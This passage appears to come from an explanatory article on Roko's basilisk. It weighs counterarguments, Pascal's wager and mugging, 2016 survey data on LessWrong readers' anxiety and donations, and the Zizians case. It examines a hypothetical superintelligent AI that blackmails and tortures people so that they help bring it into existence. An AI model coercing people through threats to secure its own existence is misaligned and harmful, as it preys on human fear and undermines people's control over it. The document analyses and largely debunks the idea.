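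The possibility of being a copy can even be a reason to refuse. If the AI runs the copy to find out whether threats would work, a refusal shows that they wouldn't. RationalWiki therefore suggests that worried readers act as though someone were already simulating them, and ignore the threat. This works only if the AI runs the copy before it settles on a policy, because a copy it runs later cannot change the policy and may suffer for refusing.

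Building the copies would also be difficult. The AI would have to reconstruct people who might have died centuries earlier, and much of the necessary information would be lost. RationalWiki argues that if an AI cannot predict that a person would refuse blackmail, its simulation is either too poor to learn from or too unlike the person to be worth punishing. But an AI could predict some of people's behavior without being able to simulate them, since guessing whether someone gave money to an AI project takes far less information than recreating their mind. Such an AI would have no copies, so the reader could not be one.

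RationalWiki suggests that the AI could never rule out being in a simulation itself, run by a more powerful AI to test whether it would torture people. This might make it hesitate, but it wouldn't know what the tester wanted, since a tester that punished mercy is as easy to imagine as one that punished cruelty.

### A tiny chance of an enormous punishment

A donor can take the punishment seriously without thinking it likely. The inequality c < L × (r − s) can hold even if r is only slightly larger than s, as long as L is large enough. In a message that RationalWiki quotes, Roko put the probability of the harm he feared at something like 1 in 500. If the difference between r and s is 1 in 500, helping is worthwhile when the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as the cost of helping, as a long enough torture would be.

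The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in much the same way for living as a Christian. He reasoned that the sacrifice is finite and the possible reward infinite, so even a small chance that God exists should be enough to justify it. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler discusses how the basilisk draws on older religious arguments. She treats expectations of a superintelligence that acts like a person as an example of implicit religion.

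Yudkowsky had described a more troubling version of the problem in 2007, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to kill more people than ordinary notation can write out. The victim almost certainly shouldn't believe him. But the stranger can always name a larger number, and a short phrase can describe one so vast that the victim's doubt may not grow fast enough to cancel it out. If it doesn't, the victim should pay, according to a calculation of expected losses. Yudkowsky thought this showed that something was wrong with the calculation, and he did not recommend paying.

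Pointing out how unlikely the basilisk is therefore doesn't settle the matter. RationalWiki lists many things that would all have to be true, including that the AI could reconstruct the donor, had no better use for its resources, and had adopted timeless decision theory. If six conditions each had a 1 in 10 chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all six would be one in a million, but a believer could offset that by imagining a torture a million times longer.

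One way to stop this is to cap L. If nothing that could happen to a person counts as more than 100,000 times as bad as c, they can ignore any difference in chances smaller than 1 in 100,000. But they must then treat some long tortures as no worse than much shorter ones.

Another objection is about s, the chance of being punished despite complying. Critics of Pascal observed that another god might punish people who believed only out of self-interest. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion under Roko's post, arguing that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. If AI A would torture everyone who didn't help it, AI B would torture everyone who helped A, and the two are equally likely, then r − s is zero and the threat gives no reason to comply, however terrible the punishment. In 2020 Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said it had the same flaw.

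However, the balance has to be very close. If A has a chance of two in a million and B one in a million, the difference is one in a million, and a large enough L again makes helping worthwhile. A believer can argue that A is more likely, on grounds that Pascal's mugger lacks. Many researchers expect somebody to build a superintelligent AI, almost any such AI would benefit from existing sooner, and far more people have thought about A than about B.

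Yet opposing AIs are less far-fetched than gods who punish belief. If two laboratories are competing to build the first superintelligence, helping one makes the other's success less likely. Any AI with a motive to punish people who failed to help it would then have a similar motive to punish those who helped its rival. An AI that wanted to discourage blackmail might also punish people who gave in to it. All these AIs want to exist, but that leads them to make incompatible demands.

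Someone who wanted to obey would need to know which AI will win, what it will want people to have done, and which present actions bring it closer. Funding safety research might please the AI that Roko described and displease one that safety research would have prevented. These considerations leave very little reason to be confident about whether r or s is larger, though they don't prove that the two are equal.

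An enormous L also gives none of these AIs a reason to carry out the punishment. The donor sees no punishment and responds only to the one they imagine. A longer punishment also means a higher k, because a thousand years of torture takes more computing than a day of it, and a benevolent AI would count it as far worse.

### What belief has done so far

No AI has tortured anyone for failing to help create it, so any effect the basilisk has had on people comes from belief alone. Roko mentioned a person at SIAI who had nightmares, and some commenters thought just reading his post had put them in greater danger. RationalWiki began receiving emails from LessWrong readers who knew the idea was silly but were distressed by it anyway. It wrote its article on the basilisk partly to help them. The deleted discussions had contained many of the counterarguments, so the ban made reassurance harder to find.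 Roko left the site and later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

RationalWiki reports that in a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, 8.8 per cent of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, another 11.8 per cent had felt it "only because I worry about everything", and 79.4 per cent had felt none. It adds that respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not be typical even of LessWrong.

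The wording also affected the results. Only 331 people said they had felt anxious, but when asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about the basilisk, 804 gave an answer other than "I haven't". Of those 804, 711 had never worried for longer than about an hour, and only eight had worried for more than a month. At the time of the survey, 29 people said they were worrying about it, and 60 more said they were doing so only because they worried about everything.

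Far fewer people believed the argument than feared it. Of the respondents, 75 (5.1 per cent) called it correct without reservation. Eight of them had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was, and a few per cent of answers to almost any survey question are careless or joking. Someone can be frightened by a threat they think is probably empty, as the inequality allows when L is very large.

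People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk. Their fear depended on their own state of mind, which would be the same whatever a future AI intended to do. We would expect this if tracking is zero.

Fear is useful to the AI only if it makes people help. Roko's AI demanded donations, and the obvious recipient was SIAI, by then called MIRI. At first sight, the threat seems to have worked, because respondents who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, and so were those who had ever worried about the argument.

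The amounts suggest otherwise. The 75 respondents who believed the argument reported giving MIRI $6,601 in total, an average of about $88 each. That was about 5 per cent of all reported donations, which matches their share of the respondents. Among people who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was $10. Anyone who expected to be tortured for keeping part of their income would have given more than that.

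A more ordinary explanation for the higher rate of giving is that people who take the dangers of AI seriously are more likely both to donate to MIRI and to have read enough about superintelligence to be frightened by the basilisk. The survey cannot separate this from an effect of the basilisk itself. The amounts are unverified, and the groups are so small that one false answer could change the totals considerably.

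Other responses would have helped the AI little. Some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase their traces so that no future AI could reconstruct and torture them. One person, angry about the deleted discussions, threatened to respond to each censored post by making a global catastrophe slightly more likely, through emails to right-wing bloggers that might lead to harmful regulation. RationalWiki reports that LessWrong took the threat seriously but Yudkowsky did not give in.

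At least one frightened user later argued on the forum that the rational response was to speed up AI development. That is closer to the behavior such an AI would be trying to cause, but the argument doesn't show that the user acted on it.

The most serious case is that of Ziz LaSota, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety and later gathered followers known as the Zizians. Futurism's *Dark Beginnings* describes her as obsessed with the basilisk. Beam (2025), in *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, reported that she and her followers were in jail and six people were dead. Members of the group had allegedly killed their landlord, one member's parents and a Border Patrol agent.

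LaSota feared almost the reverse of Roko's threat. On her blog, which Beam quotes, she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's AI would punish her for giving up, so nothing she did could have satisfied both it and the coalition. She was therefore already afraid of the kind of opposing AI described in the reply to Pascal.

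She does not seem to have obeyed the AIs she feared. Byron (2025), in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, describes the Zizians as believing that their job was to make sure AI would be benevolent. The reporting also does not show that fear of the basilisk led to the killings. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to LessWrong, used to discuss the dangers of AI with LaSota on long walks. Salamon pointed instead to the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone, which she told reporters was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". People can hold that belief without expecting any AI to punish them.
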